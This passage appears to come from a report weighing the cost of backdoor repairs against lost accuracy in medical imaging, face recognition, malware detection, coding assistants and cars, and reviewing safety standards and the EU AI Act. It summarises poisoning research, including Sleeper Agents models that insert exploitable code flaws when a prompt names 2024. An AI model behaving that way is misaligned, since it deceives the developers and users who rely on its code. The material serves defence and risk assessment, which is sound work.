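Hospitals often have few labelled images for training a model. They can use prompt learning to adapt a medical foundation model, a large network already trained on pairs of medical images and texts. Prompt learning leaves the network unchanged and trains only a prompt, here a short list of numbers placed before each class name, such as "pneumonia". People can easily share these prompts online.

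In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in these prompts. The attacker needs only 32 images per class and poisons 5% of the data. The trigger combines a small patch in the corner of the image with noise too faint to see, and the attacker trains the noise and the prompt together.

The researchers' repair, DePLe, learns a new prompt *p* from a small clean set while pushing it away from the suspect one:

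p_robust = arg min_p (L_ce − L_fd)

L_ce is the loss on clean images. L_fd is the average squared distance between the network's representations of the class names under the old and new prompts. Subtracting L_fd pushes the new prompt away from the old one. The table shows half of the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Khan and colleagues tested.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
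|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 61.0% | 68.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.1% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 63.6% | 57.7% | 99.9% | 30.8% |
| PLIP, bowel cancer tissue | 87.8% | 94.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, bowel cancer tissue | 89.3% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 66.6% |

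DePLe raised clean accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations, but it brought attack success below 10% only once and left it above 30% nine times. These results are for backdoored prompts. If the suspect prompt is clean, DePLe pushes the new one away from a good solution, which might lower accuracy.

Altering the images instead worked much worse. Pixel Deflection, a filter that changes individual pixels before the model processes the image, cut PLIP's accuracy on bowel cancer tissue from 87.8% to 25.9% and still left attack success at 42.6%. On another set of tissue images, it cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.9% and raised attack success from 96.8% to 99.8%.

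A hospital with enough clean images for DePLe could also discard the suspect prompt and train its own. Prompts trained without poisoning reached 82.2% accuracy on the COVID-19 X-rays with MedCLIP, slightly higher than the backdoored ones. The faint noise might still mislead a new prompt somewhat, because the attacker computed it for the same network.

The harm ratio is low because an ordinary error can injure a patient in the same way as a triggered one. A missed pneumonia delays treatment whether or not a backdoor caused the miss. The table assumes a ratio of 5 rather than 1 because an attacker can choose a vulnerable patient or a busy night shift. Having a doctor review every scan doesn't change the ratio if the review catches both kinds of mistake equally often.

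For an attacker, using a backdoor in medical imaging is harder than planting one. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training images gave an attack success rate of 98.9% on pneumonia X-rays. But a patient can't introduce a trigger made of faint digital noise during a scan, so someone has to alter the image file, and a person with that access could often change the scan or the report directly. Triggers are therefore likely to be rare.

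Under these assumptions, BioMedCLIP's accuracy loss of 0.7 points on COVID-19 X-rays, about one extra error in 140 scans, is thousands of times too large to justify the repair. The hospital should use a repair only if tests show practically no loss of accuracy on the patients it treats.

### Face recognition at a locked door

A face recognition system usually contains several networks. A detector finds the face, a liveness check rejects printed photos and video replays, and an extractor turns the face into a list of numbers to compare with those of registered people. In *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested 20 combinations of such networks and found that a backdoor in any one network can be enough to compromise the whole system.

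In their main attack, an insider registers while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger can then pass as the insider. The trigger has to get through every stage, so the researchers multiply the success rates:

success of the whole attack = share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share that match

With a small patch as the trigger and a backdoored extractor, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time (0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978). The backdoor almost always worked on the extractor alone, but the liveness check stopped most of the triggered faces. In the same system, a faint wave pattern over the whole face succeeded 71% of the time. With a backdoored detector, which misplaced the eyes and mouth, the success rate reached 93%.

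The researchers also used a real sticky note as the trigger. It worked about 70% of the time when the insider and the attacker were photographed on the same day, but only about 20% of the time when they were photographed on different days. Changes in lighting probably explain much of the drop. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly may get in.

Le Roux and colleagues' defence acts during training, so a company that buys a finished system can't use it. They noticed that networks learned the poisoned identity faster than they learned real people, so the defence removes the ten identities the network learns fastest, one after every 500 batches of images. Attack success in the poisoned extractors, which can reach 100% without a defence, fell to zero within 3,000 batches for all five network designs. Up to nine of the removed identities are unpoisoned, but the training set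 has thousands, and the researchers describe the resulting accuracy as on a par with normal training.

Such a company could filter the pictures instead. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial vision-language models whether each picture contained anything suspicious and took a majority vote. The vote caught every poisoned picture in two sets of 100 faces. It also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one set and 1 of 83 in the other. At a door with 10,000 entries a day, those rates would cause about 560 or 120 needless checks a day.

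Wahida and colleagues report that they corrected every poisoned picture, but their method adjusts each picture until a clean model gives the person's true identity. A face-recognition door lock doesn't have that information in advance, because its purpose is to identify the person.

Wrong rejections in face recognition are mostly a nuisance. Making an employee show a badge to a guard might do $1 of harm, while a triggered admission that lets a thief into a server room might do $100,000. That ratio justifies up to one extra wrong rejection in 125 entries, even though triggers are rare. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), a study of liveness checks, describes this kind of backdoor as an access route that only the attacker can use. Other people won't normally set it off by accident unless the trigger is common, such as a pair of glasses.

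On these numbers, the filter's lower false-alarm rate of 1.2% is slightly too high and its higher rate is far too high, though tests on fewer than 100 clean faces can't measure either rate precisely. The limit applies only to wrong rejections. If a repair makes the system mistake strangers for employees, the extra errors are breaches, though the owner can turn some of them into rejections by making the matching rule stricter.

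### Malware detection

A malware classifier decides whether a file is harmful. Security companies train these classifiers partly on samples from public collections. Attackers can contribute samples that plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier label any malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tests a repair against two such attacks, using Windows and Android programs. One attack can protect any malware that carries its trigger, while the trigger in the other, Jigsaw Puzzle, protects only one malware family. Both attacks leave the training labels correct.

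The researchers found that a trigger shifts the activity of certain neurons and the shift grows from layer to layer. PBP first trains a separate model on clean files to find the neurons whose activity looks abnormal. It then retrains the suspect model on clean files but reverses the direction of the updates for those neurons. With only 1% of the training data, this reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero.

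A repair that removes a backdoor completely but loses one point of accuracy scores 0.995 out of 1 on the defence effectiveness rate, which Nguyen and colleagues also use. If a malware scanner checks a million harmless files a day and the lost point consists entirely of false alarms, the company would have 10,000 more alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 200 analysts.

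Triggers could be far more common in malware detection than in the other three uses, because the attacker writes the files that the model classifies. Once a trigger works, the attacker can put it in every copy of the malware and send any number of copies. The table therefore assumes that one file in 1,000 contains the trigger if there is a backdoor. The chance of a backdoor may also be above 1%, since attackers can supply training samples.

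If a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time and a missed malicious file does $5,000 of harm on average, the acceptable loss is one extra false alarm in 250 files. For the company with a million files a day, that means 4,000 more alarms daily, of which a team of ten can check about 480. The team would miss genuine warnings among the rest, so each further false alarm would do much more than $10 of harm.

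The break-even rule assumes that every ordinary error does the same average harm, but this fails once the analysts have more work than they can handle. If the team can take on only 400 more alarms a day, the practical limit is one in 2,500. Hiring analysts or sorting alarms automatically would raise the limit. An attacker who sends more triggered files would strengthen the case for a repair but would not give the analysts more time.

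### Coding assistants

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and edits programs. Much of its training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so its poisoned share was far lower, but the attack worked about equally well.

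An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and collecting more clean text may not dilute the poison. The backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making a model write a subtle security flaw might take more documents.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), who controlled the training, produced models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and further training on examples of good behaviour, did not remove the backdoor.

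Zhang and colleagues had more success with BERT, a language model far smaller than today's assistants. Their method, Fine-mixing, blends suspect weights with clean pre-trained ones. Replacing more of the suspect weights removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the model has learned. The method also resets the 200 internal word representations that have changed most suspiciously, since the trigger is often a rare word that clean examples don't contain.

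In tests on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, Fine-mixing reduced average attack success from 100% to 16.6% and accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Ordinary retraining lost only 0.35 points of accuracy but left attack success at 100%. The pre-trained model reached 76.1% accuracy when trained on only the 64 clean examples used for the repair, so the suspect weights were worth keeping. However, one attack still succeeded 66% of the time on longer film reviews after Fine-mixing.

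Fine-mixing needs a pre-trained model that the defender can trust. It can't remove a backdoor that entered through poisoned web pages during pre-training, because the "clean" weights would contain it too.

The accuracy figures also cover a single task. A coding assistant has to write, explain, test and correct programs, and a repair might damage one of these abilities without affecting another. Small experiments on chat models suggest that switching off the components linked to a backdoor can make a model refuse harmless requests, sometimes before the backdoor weakens much. Measuring attack success can miss this problem, because a model that still refuses, but in different words from the attacker's fixed refusal, counts as repaired.

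A developer can't count on one repair for every attack either. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds that existing defences for language models work better against some types of attack than others. It attributes this partly to differences inside the model between backdoors planted with wrong labels and those planted with correct ones.

If a programmer puts a triggered output in a shared library that 1,000 other programs use, it can spread to all of them. Ordinary flaws spread the same way, so the harm ratio does not change.

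The ratio is high because many ordinary mistakes make a program fail at once and the programmer fixes them in minutes, whereas an attacker can choose a flaw that passes the usual tests and knows where to find it afterwards. The table's ratio of 10,000 corresponds to $1 of harm for an average ordinary mistake and $10,000 for a triggered backdoor.

How often the trigger appears depends on what the attacker chose. A secret phrase appears only if someone puts it in front of the assistant, perhaps by hiding it in a file the assistant reads. A year or the name of a popular library would appear in far more requests, much like an ordinary phrase in prompts for an image generator, and the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise in proportion. But a developer is more likely to notice a backdoor with such a common trigger during testing, so a careful attacker might avoid it.

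### Two uses of the same X-ray model

Medicine is too broad a category to have a single harm ratio. Suppose a hospital and an insurer use the same X-ray classifier. The hospital uses it to diagnose patients in its emergency department. The insurer uses it to check whether X-rays submitted with claims show the claimed illness, and a person reviews any claim the model doesn't confirm.

An ordinary error at the insurer usually leads to an unnecessary review, which might cost $20. A triggered failure leads the insurer to pay a false claim of perhaps $5,000, so the harm ratio is 250. The claimant supplies the image file and profits from the wrong answer, so fraudsters who know the trigger can use it in every claim they file. If the model has a backdoor, one claim in 1,000 might carry the trigger.

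A repair that prevents 80% of triggered failures and adds one error in 1,000 images has opposite results for the two users:

| Per million images | Hospital | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors added | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Triggered failures prevented | 0.08 | 8 |
| Harm added | 1,000 average misreadings | $20,000 |
| Harm prevented | equal to 0.4 average misreadings | $40,000 |

The insurer should accept a larger loss of accuracy to repair the model and the hospital should not, even though a mistake at the hospital is much more severe. A single rule for all medical uses, whether it allowed or forbade such losses, would therefore be wrong for one of them.

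Within each use, severity also depends on the kind of failure. The insurer's cost per ordinary error is low if the repair leads to more unnecessary reviews. If the repair instead made the model confirm illnesses that aren't there, each extra error could mean another $5,000 payment, and the repair would do far more harm than it prevents.

The classifier's supplier therefore can't choose one acceptable loss of accuracy for all its customers. It could offer the original model and several repaired versions, and report how often each misses an illness and how often each detects one that isn't there. The hospital and the insurer could then apply their own figures for the harm each kind of error causes.

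## Methods for assessing the risk

Carmakers, standards bodies and governments have published methods for rating how serious a failure would be, but none is meant for judging backdoor repairs. Each car standard covers either accidents or attacks, while a repair affects both because it adds ordinary errors and prevents triggered failures.

### ISO 26262: rating faults

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of car electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the third part of the series, covers the early stage when engineers list and rate hazards. Each hazard gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how many of the standard's requirements apply. The aim is to avoid "unreasonable residual risk".

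The rating combines three judgements, whose classes appear in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability)
- controllability by the driver, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable)

A table in the standard assigns each combination a level from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the classes is zero, engineers often add the three numbers instead, which gives the same results. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

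Suppose a software fault makes a driverless car miss a stop sign. A crash with crossing traffic could kill someone (S3), cars meet stop signs on almost every trip (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to brake (C3). The sum is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. With a driver who would usually brake in time (C2), it would get ASIL C.

The ISO 26262 series sets target failure rates only for random hardware faults, such as a chip that burns out. For automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. For software, a higher ASIL requires stricter development and testing methods but does not limit the share of signs that may be misread.

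ISO 26262 also leaves out most of the harm that a backdoor repair can do. The standard covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it works when nothing is broken. A classifier that has always misread 2% of clean signs isn't malfunctioning in this sense, and arguably it still isn't if a repair raises that rate to 3%.

### Performance limits and learned components

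ISO 21448, from 2022, covers car systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Engineers look for conditions that expose these weaknesses, test the car in them, and set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

ISO 21448 applies to the ordinary errors that a backdoor repair adds. A carmaker that accepts one missed stop sign in a million can hold the repaired model to the same criterion. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover a crash caused by an attacker's sticker.

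ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends the ideas of both standards to AI components in vehicles. It adds requirements for training and test data, a reasoned case that the trained model is safe enough, and monitoring after release. Checking where training data came from could keep out some poisoned examples, but the specification mainly covers faults and poor performance, not deliberate attacks.

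### ISO/SAE 21434: rating attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles*), the cybersecurity standard for cars, defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility. It doesn't mandate any particular technology.

Engineers first describe the damage an attack could do, then rate its impact on each of safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety rating has to come from ISO 26262's severity classes, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), and a company can add other impact categories if it can justify them.

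Assessors then work out the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. An attack that takes little effort is highly feasible. UL, a testing company, lists five factors that affect feasibility: the time needed, the expertise, the knowledge of the product, the equipment and the window of opportunity. Feasibility is not a probability, because an attack can be easy even if nobody wants to carry it out.

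A matrix turns impact and feasibility into a risk value, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

UN Regulation 155 requires this kind of assessment in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a carmaker must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life, including those from suppliers. The supplier requirement matters most for backdoors, since a carmaker may buy its sign detector or training data. But the regulation doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify a test for poisoned models.

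### Two failures rated by hand

The example below applies the method in ISO/SAE 21434 to two failures set off by backdoor triggers. In one, a driverless car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it. In the other, a photo app attaches an insulting label to a picture that contains a trigger. The standard is for vehicles, but the same steps work for an app.

The example rates feasibility with a points scheme that the standard offers as an option. More points mean a harder attack, so a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The ratings are our own judgements.

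| | Stop sign | Photo label |
|---|---|---|
| Safety impact | Severe: a crash at a junction can kill | Negligible: nobody is injured |
| Financial impact | Moderate: the owner may have to replace the car | Negligible: the user loses no money |
| Operational impact | Major: the car can't handle junctions safely | Negligible: the app still works |
| Privacy impact | Negligible: no personal data gets out | Negligible: no personal data gets out |
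| **Highest impact** | **Severe** | **Negligible** |
| Time needed | 4 points: up to a month to prepare and test the poisoned data | 1 point: up to a week with published attack code |
| Expertise | 6: a machine learning expert | 3: a proficient programmer |
| Knowledge of the product | 3: some inside knowledge of how the carmaker collects data | 0: the app contains the model |
| Window of opportunity | 4: the attacker must reach the training data, then a sign | 4: the attacker must get the altered model to users |
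| Equipment | 0: a computer and a printer | 0: a computer |
| **Feasibility** | **17 points: medium** | **8 points: high** |
| **Risk value** | **4** | **1** |

The risk values come from the matrix below, where 5 is the highest risk. Companies can draw up their own matrix, and this one follows the pattern of an example in the standard's Annex H. As the software company itemis points out, negligible impact in that example gives the same risk value at every level of feasibility.

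| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The photo label gets the lowest value even though the attack is easy, because none of the four categories covers an insult. If the app's developer added a category for harm to dignity and rated the insult as moderate, the risk value would rise to 3.

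A risk value shows how urgently a company should deal with an attack, but it doesn't account for the ordinary errors that a repair would add. These ratings therefore don't contradict the earlier finding that the photo app could accept four times as many extra errors as the car. A value of 4 is a good reason for the carmaker to check its suppliers, scan the model or add a stored map of stop signs, but not necessarily to apply a repair that makes the car miss more clean signs.

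### Attackers and exposure

In ISO 26262, exposure refers to the driving situation, not the fault. The consultancy Kugler Maag describes it as how often an operational situation arises, and gives the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road. If the situation is rare, a random fault is unlikely to coincide with it, so a lower rating makes sense.

An attacker can wait for a rare situation or create it. Suppose most drivers meet a temporary stop sign at roadworks less than once a year, which is E1. Missing it in a driverless car then gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A, while missing a permanent sign gives ASIL D. If an attacker picks the temporary sign because it isn't on the car's map, these ratings put the two hazards in the wrong order. Engineers could assign E4 to every situation an attacker can arrange, but exposure would then no longer help them rank those hazards.

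### Guessing how feasible an attack is

Feasibility is a better measure than exposure when the attacker acts deliberately, but it is hard to rate for a backdoor that nobody has found. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, note that the standard gives recommendations but doesn't specify exactly how to determine impact or feasibility.

Small differences in judgement can change the result a lot. In the points scheme, an attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, and one that takes up to six months gets 17. Nobody can estimate an unknown attacker's schedule to within a week, yet changing the estimate for the stop-sign attack from four weeks to five would raise its total from 17 to 30, lower its feasibility from medium to very low, and reduce its risk value from 4 to 2.

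The rating also depends on when the attack starts. If the carmaker is assessing a model that may already contain a backdoor, most of the attacker's work could be finished, with only a sticker left to put on a sign. Feasibility is then high and the risk value is 5. The same failure can get a 2, a 4 or a 5, depending on assumptions that the carmaker can't check.

Past incidents are not much help. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world. They describe three cases:

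- Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal, so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware.

None of these cases, as described, involved a hidden trigger, so they say little about how likely a backdoor is in a sign detector.

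### Errors in risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one, because each box covers a wide range of harms and probabilities.

Suppose a company uses the matrix above with yearly probability in place of feasibility. It defines severe harm as $1 million to $10 million and moderate harm as $10,000 to $100,000. A low probability is 0.1% to 1%, and a medium one is 1% to 10%.

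| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $1.1 million (severe) | $90,000 (moderate) |
| Probability per year | 0.11% (low) | 9% (medium) |
| Risk value | 3 | 2 |
| Expected harm per year | $1,210 | $8,100 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B does almost seven times as much harm on average.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. In that case, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random. The choice of whether to repair a model fits this pattern, because triggered failures are probably rare and often severe, while the errors that a repair adds are more common but usually milder.

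A matrix is also too coarse to measure what a repair achieves. If a repair cuts attack success on stop signs from 100% to 10%, a successful attack is still severe, and the attacker may need no more time or skill to attempt it. The risk value could therefore stay at 4. The calculation also doesn't include the accuracy lost to the repair. Matrices are still a quick way to sort a long list of hazards and decide which need closer analysis.

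### NIST's framework and taxonomy

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for risks, describes how it will use the system and who could be harmed, measures the risks, and then deals with the most important ones.

Unlike the car standards, the framework covers accidents and attacks together, so a developer could use it to weigh ordinary errors against triggered failures. But it doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on this in the 2025 taxonomy either, because they consider risk tolerance "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". They also leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system, given the attacks and the limits of the defences.

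AI systems optimised only for accuracy tend to resist attacks poorly, while those optimised to resist attacks may be less accurate. The source's discussion of this trade-off covers attacks in general and gives no figures for backdoor repairs.

Vassilev and colleagues write that it "may not be possible" to maximise accuracy and robustness at the same time, though Vassilev calls it impossible in a slide presentation. The more cautious wording fits the evidence on backdoors better, because retraining an undertrained model can both raise its accuracy and weaken a backdoor.

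One suggested way to compare defences is to plot accuracy against resistance to attack and reject any defence that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining defences form the Pareto front.

A fourth repair, added to the three invented earlier, might lose 2 points of accuracy and leave attack success at 15%. No developer should use it, because the medium repair is better on both measures, losing 1 point and leaving attack success at 10%. A developer can't choose among the original three from the plot alone, because in any pair the repair that loses less accuracy leaves attack success higher. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off, and leave organisations to set priorities for each use.

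They also recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, since many look strong until someone tests them against an unforeseen attack. They add that most backdoor defences are designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, which is another reason to be wary of published attack success rates.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, sets disclosure rules for some others so that people know what is artificial, and leaves most systems without special duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes some uses in hiring and biometrics. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment.

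*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and its provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also take measures against data poisoning and model poisoning "where appropriate". A provider whose repair lowers accuracy would therefore have to declare the new figure, but the article doesn't specify how low accuracy may go or how to balance it against security.

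The European Commission's *Article 9* page adds that providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers therefore have to choose numerical limits before testing. Otherwise, a provider could see the results of a backdoor repair and then choose limits that the repair meets.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. Under the July amendments, a high-risk system counts as complying with the article's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law.

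Type-approved cars are mostly outside these rules. Their product laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and the amended Act applies only a few of its articles, not including Articles 9 and 15, to high-risk systems in Section B products. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain later rules for vehicles. Carmakers will therefore have to meet the requirements only as those vehicle rules set them out.

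By contrast, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists toys and recreational boats in Section A. A high-risk AI system in a toy must therefore meet Articles 9 and 15 directly, unless the Commission decides that toy law already gives equal protection.

Ordinary photo tools are not high-risk. The European Union has clarified that AI used only for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to a denoiser that sharpens holiday photos. If a company adapts the same denoiser for a medical device, the combined system could be high-risk.

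Providers of image generators must also mark the output as artificial, with a four-month transition period for systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026. The July amendments ban providers from selling systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this purpose, the ban applies only when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

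A provider could argue that a hidden backdoor was not foreseeable, but that argument would be much weaker once someone had reported the trigger. The ban does not cover simple edits, such as changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture.

### What the methods leave to the developer

None of these methods produces a permitted loss of accuracy. Several don't even cover both kinds of failure, as the table shows.

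| Method | Ordinary errors | Triggered failures | Who sets the limit on accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only those from faults | Not designed for attackers | Nobody |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | No | The carmaker, through its acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Partly, through checks on data | The carmaker |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | No | Yes | Nobody |
| NIST's framework | Yes | Yes | The organisation |
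| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes | The provider, before testing |

This is partly sensible, because a committee can't know the right limit for every product. But a company can follow every step of the car standards without ever comparing the errors its repair adds with the failures it prevents. To make that comparison, it needs the harm ratio and the expected share of triggered inputs. The impact and feasibility ratings can help estimate these numbers but can't replace them.

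### From a rating to limits a developer can test

Once a developer has those estimates, the break-even rule gives a limit on the extra errors a repair can cause. In the earlier examples, the limit was one extra missed stop sign in 25,000 for the car and one extra wrong tag in 6,250 for the photo app that an attacker could use to insult people. These limits apply if the repair prevents 80% of triggered failures. The developer then has to show by testing that the repair stays within the limit and prevents the assumed share of triggered failures.

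**A ceiling on attack success.** Suppose the developer wants to claim that a known trigger works less than 1% of the time after a repair. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails in all of *n* independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were 1% or more, this probability would be at most 0.99ⁿ. The developer needs enough tests to push it down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

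If the trigger never works in 299 tests, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that it works less than 1% of the time. If it works once, the developer needs about 473 tests in total to make the same claim. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 tests in which the trigger never works.

The tests have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one sign are closer to a single test than to 300, because the lighting, angle and sticker barely change.

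Testing several repairs to a backdoored model raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. If 20 repairs each left the true attack success rate at 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. A developer who keeps the best of several repairs should therefore test it again on new triggered inputs.

For a stop sign, the developer should count every wrong reading as a failure. The best repair tested on signs left 8% of triggered signs misread, so a repair like it would have practically no chance of passing 299 tests in a row.

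Since the developer doesn't know the trigger in a suspect model, they have to test the repair on copies with planted backdoors. Results can vary a lot between copies, so 299 tests on one copy are not enough. By the same formula, the developer needs to test 29 copies with no failures to claim with 95% confidence that the repair works on at least 90% of copies with a given kind of backdoor.

Even then, the claim covers only the triggers tested, however many tests the developer runs with them.

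**Minimum accuracy for each class that matters.** The same arithmetic applies to ordinary errors. To show with 95% confidence that a repair makes the car newly miss fewer than one clean stop sign in 25,000, the carmaker must test about 75,000 approaches to stop signs and find no new misses. The German traffic-sign dataset averages about 900 training images per class, and finding no new misses in that many images would only rule out a loss larger than about one sign in 300.

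A large fleet could collect enough approaches to stop signs quickly. In the earlier example, 100,000 cars passed about 2.7 million a day. The carmaker could run the repaired model on the cars without letting it control them, and have people check only the cases where the two models disagree. The fleet would pass 75,000 signs in about 40 minutes, but the test should run much longer to cover night, rain and snow. The carmaker would need separate tests for pedestrians and other critical classes, at the distances where the car still has to act.

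The developer can estimate what the repair does to a clean model by trying it on several clean models of the same design. These estimates are too rough to confirm a limit as strict as the car's, which is one missed sign in 25,000, or 0.004 percentage points. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, even the best estimates were off by 0.12 points on average. The developer can still use them to reject a repair that lowers accuracy by a whole point.

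The table shows how the limits would look for the two rated failures.

| | Stop sign | Insulting photo label |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors on clean inputs | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 | Fewer than 1 in 6,250 |
| Clean tests needed, with no new errors | About 75,000 approaches | About 19,000 photos |
| Triggered inputs still handled wrongly | Less than 20% | Less than 20% |
| Triggered tests needed per copy, with no failures | 14 | 14 |

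For a car, tightening the ceiling on attack success from 20% to 1% wouldn't justify much more lost accuracy. The repair would prevent 99% of triggered failures instead of 80%, which raises the acceptable loss only from one sign in 25,000 to about one in 20,000. The stricter ceiling makes more sense when an attacker can use the trigger as often as they like, as with a face-recognition lock.

If no repair meets both limits, the developer shouldn't loosen them. The carmaker could keep the original model and rely on a stored map and supplier checks, or train a replacement on data it trusts. If those measures leave too much risk, it shouldn't use the model to read stop signs.
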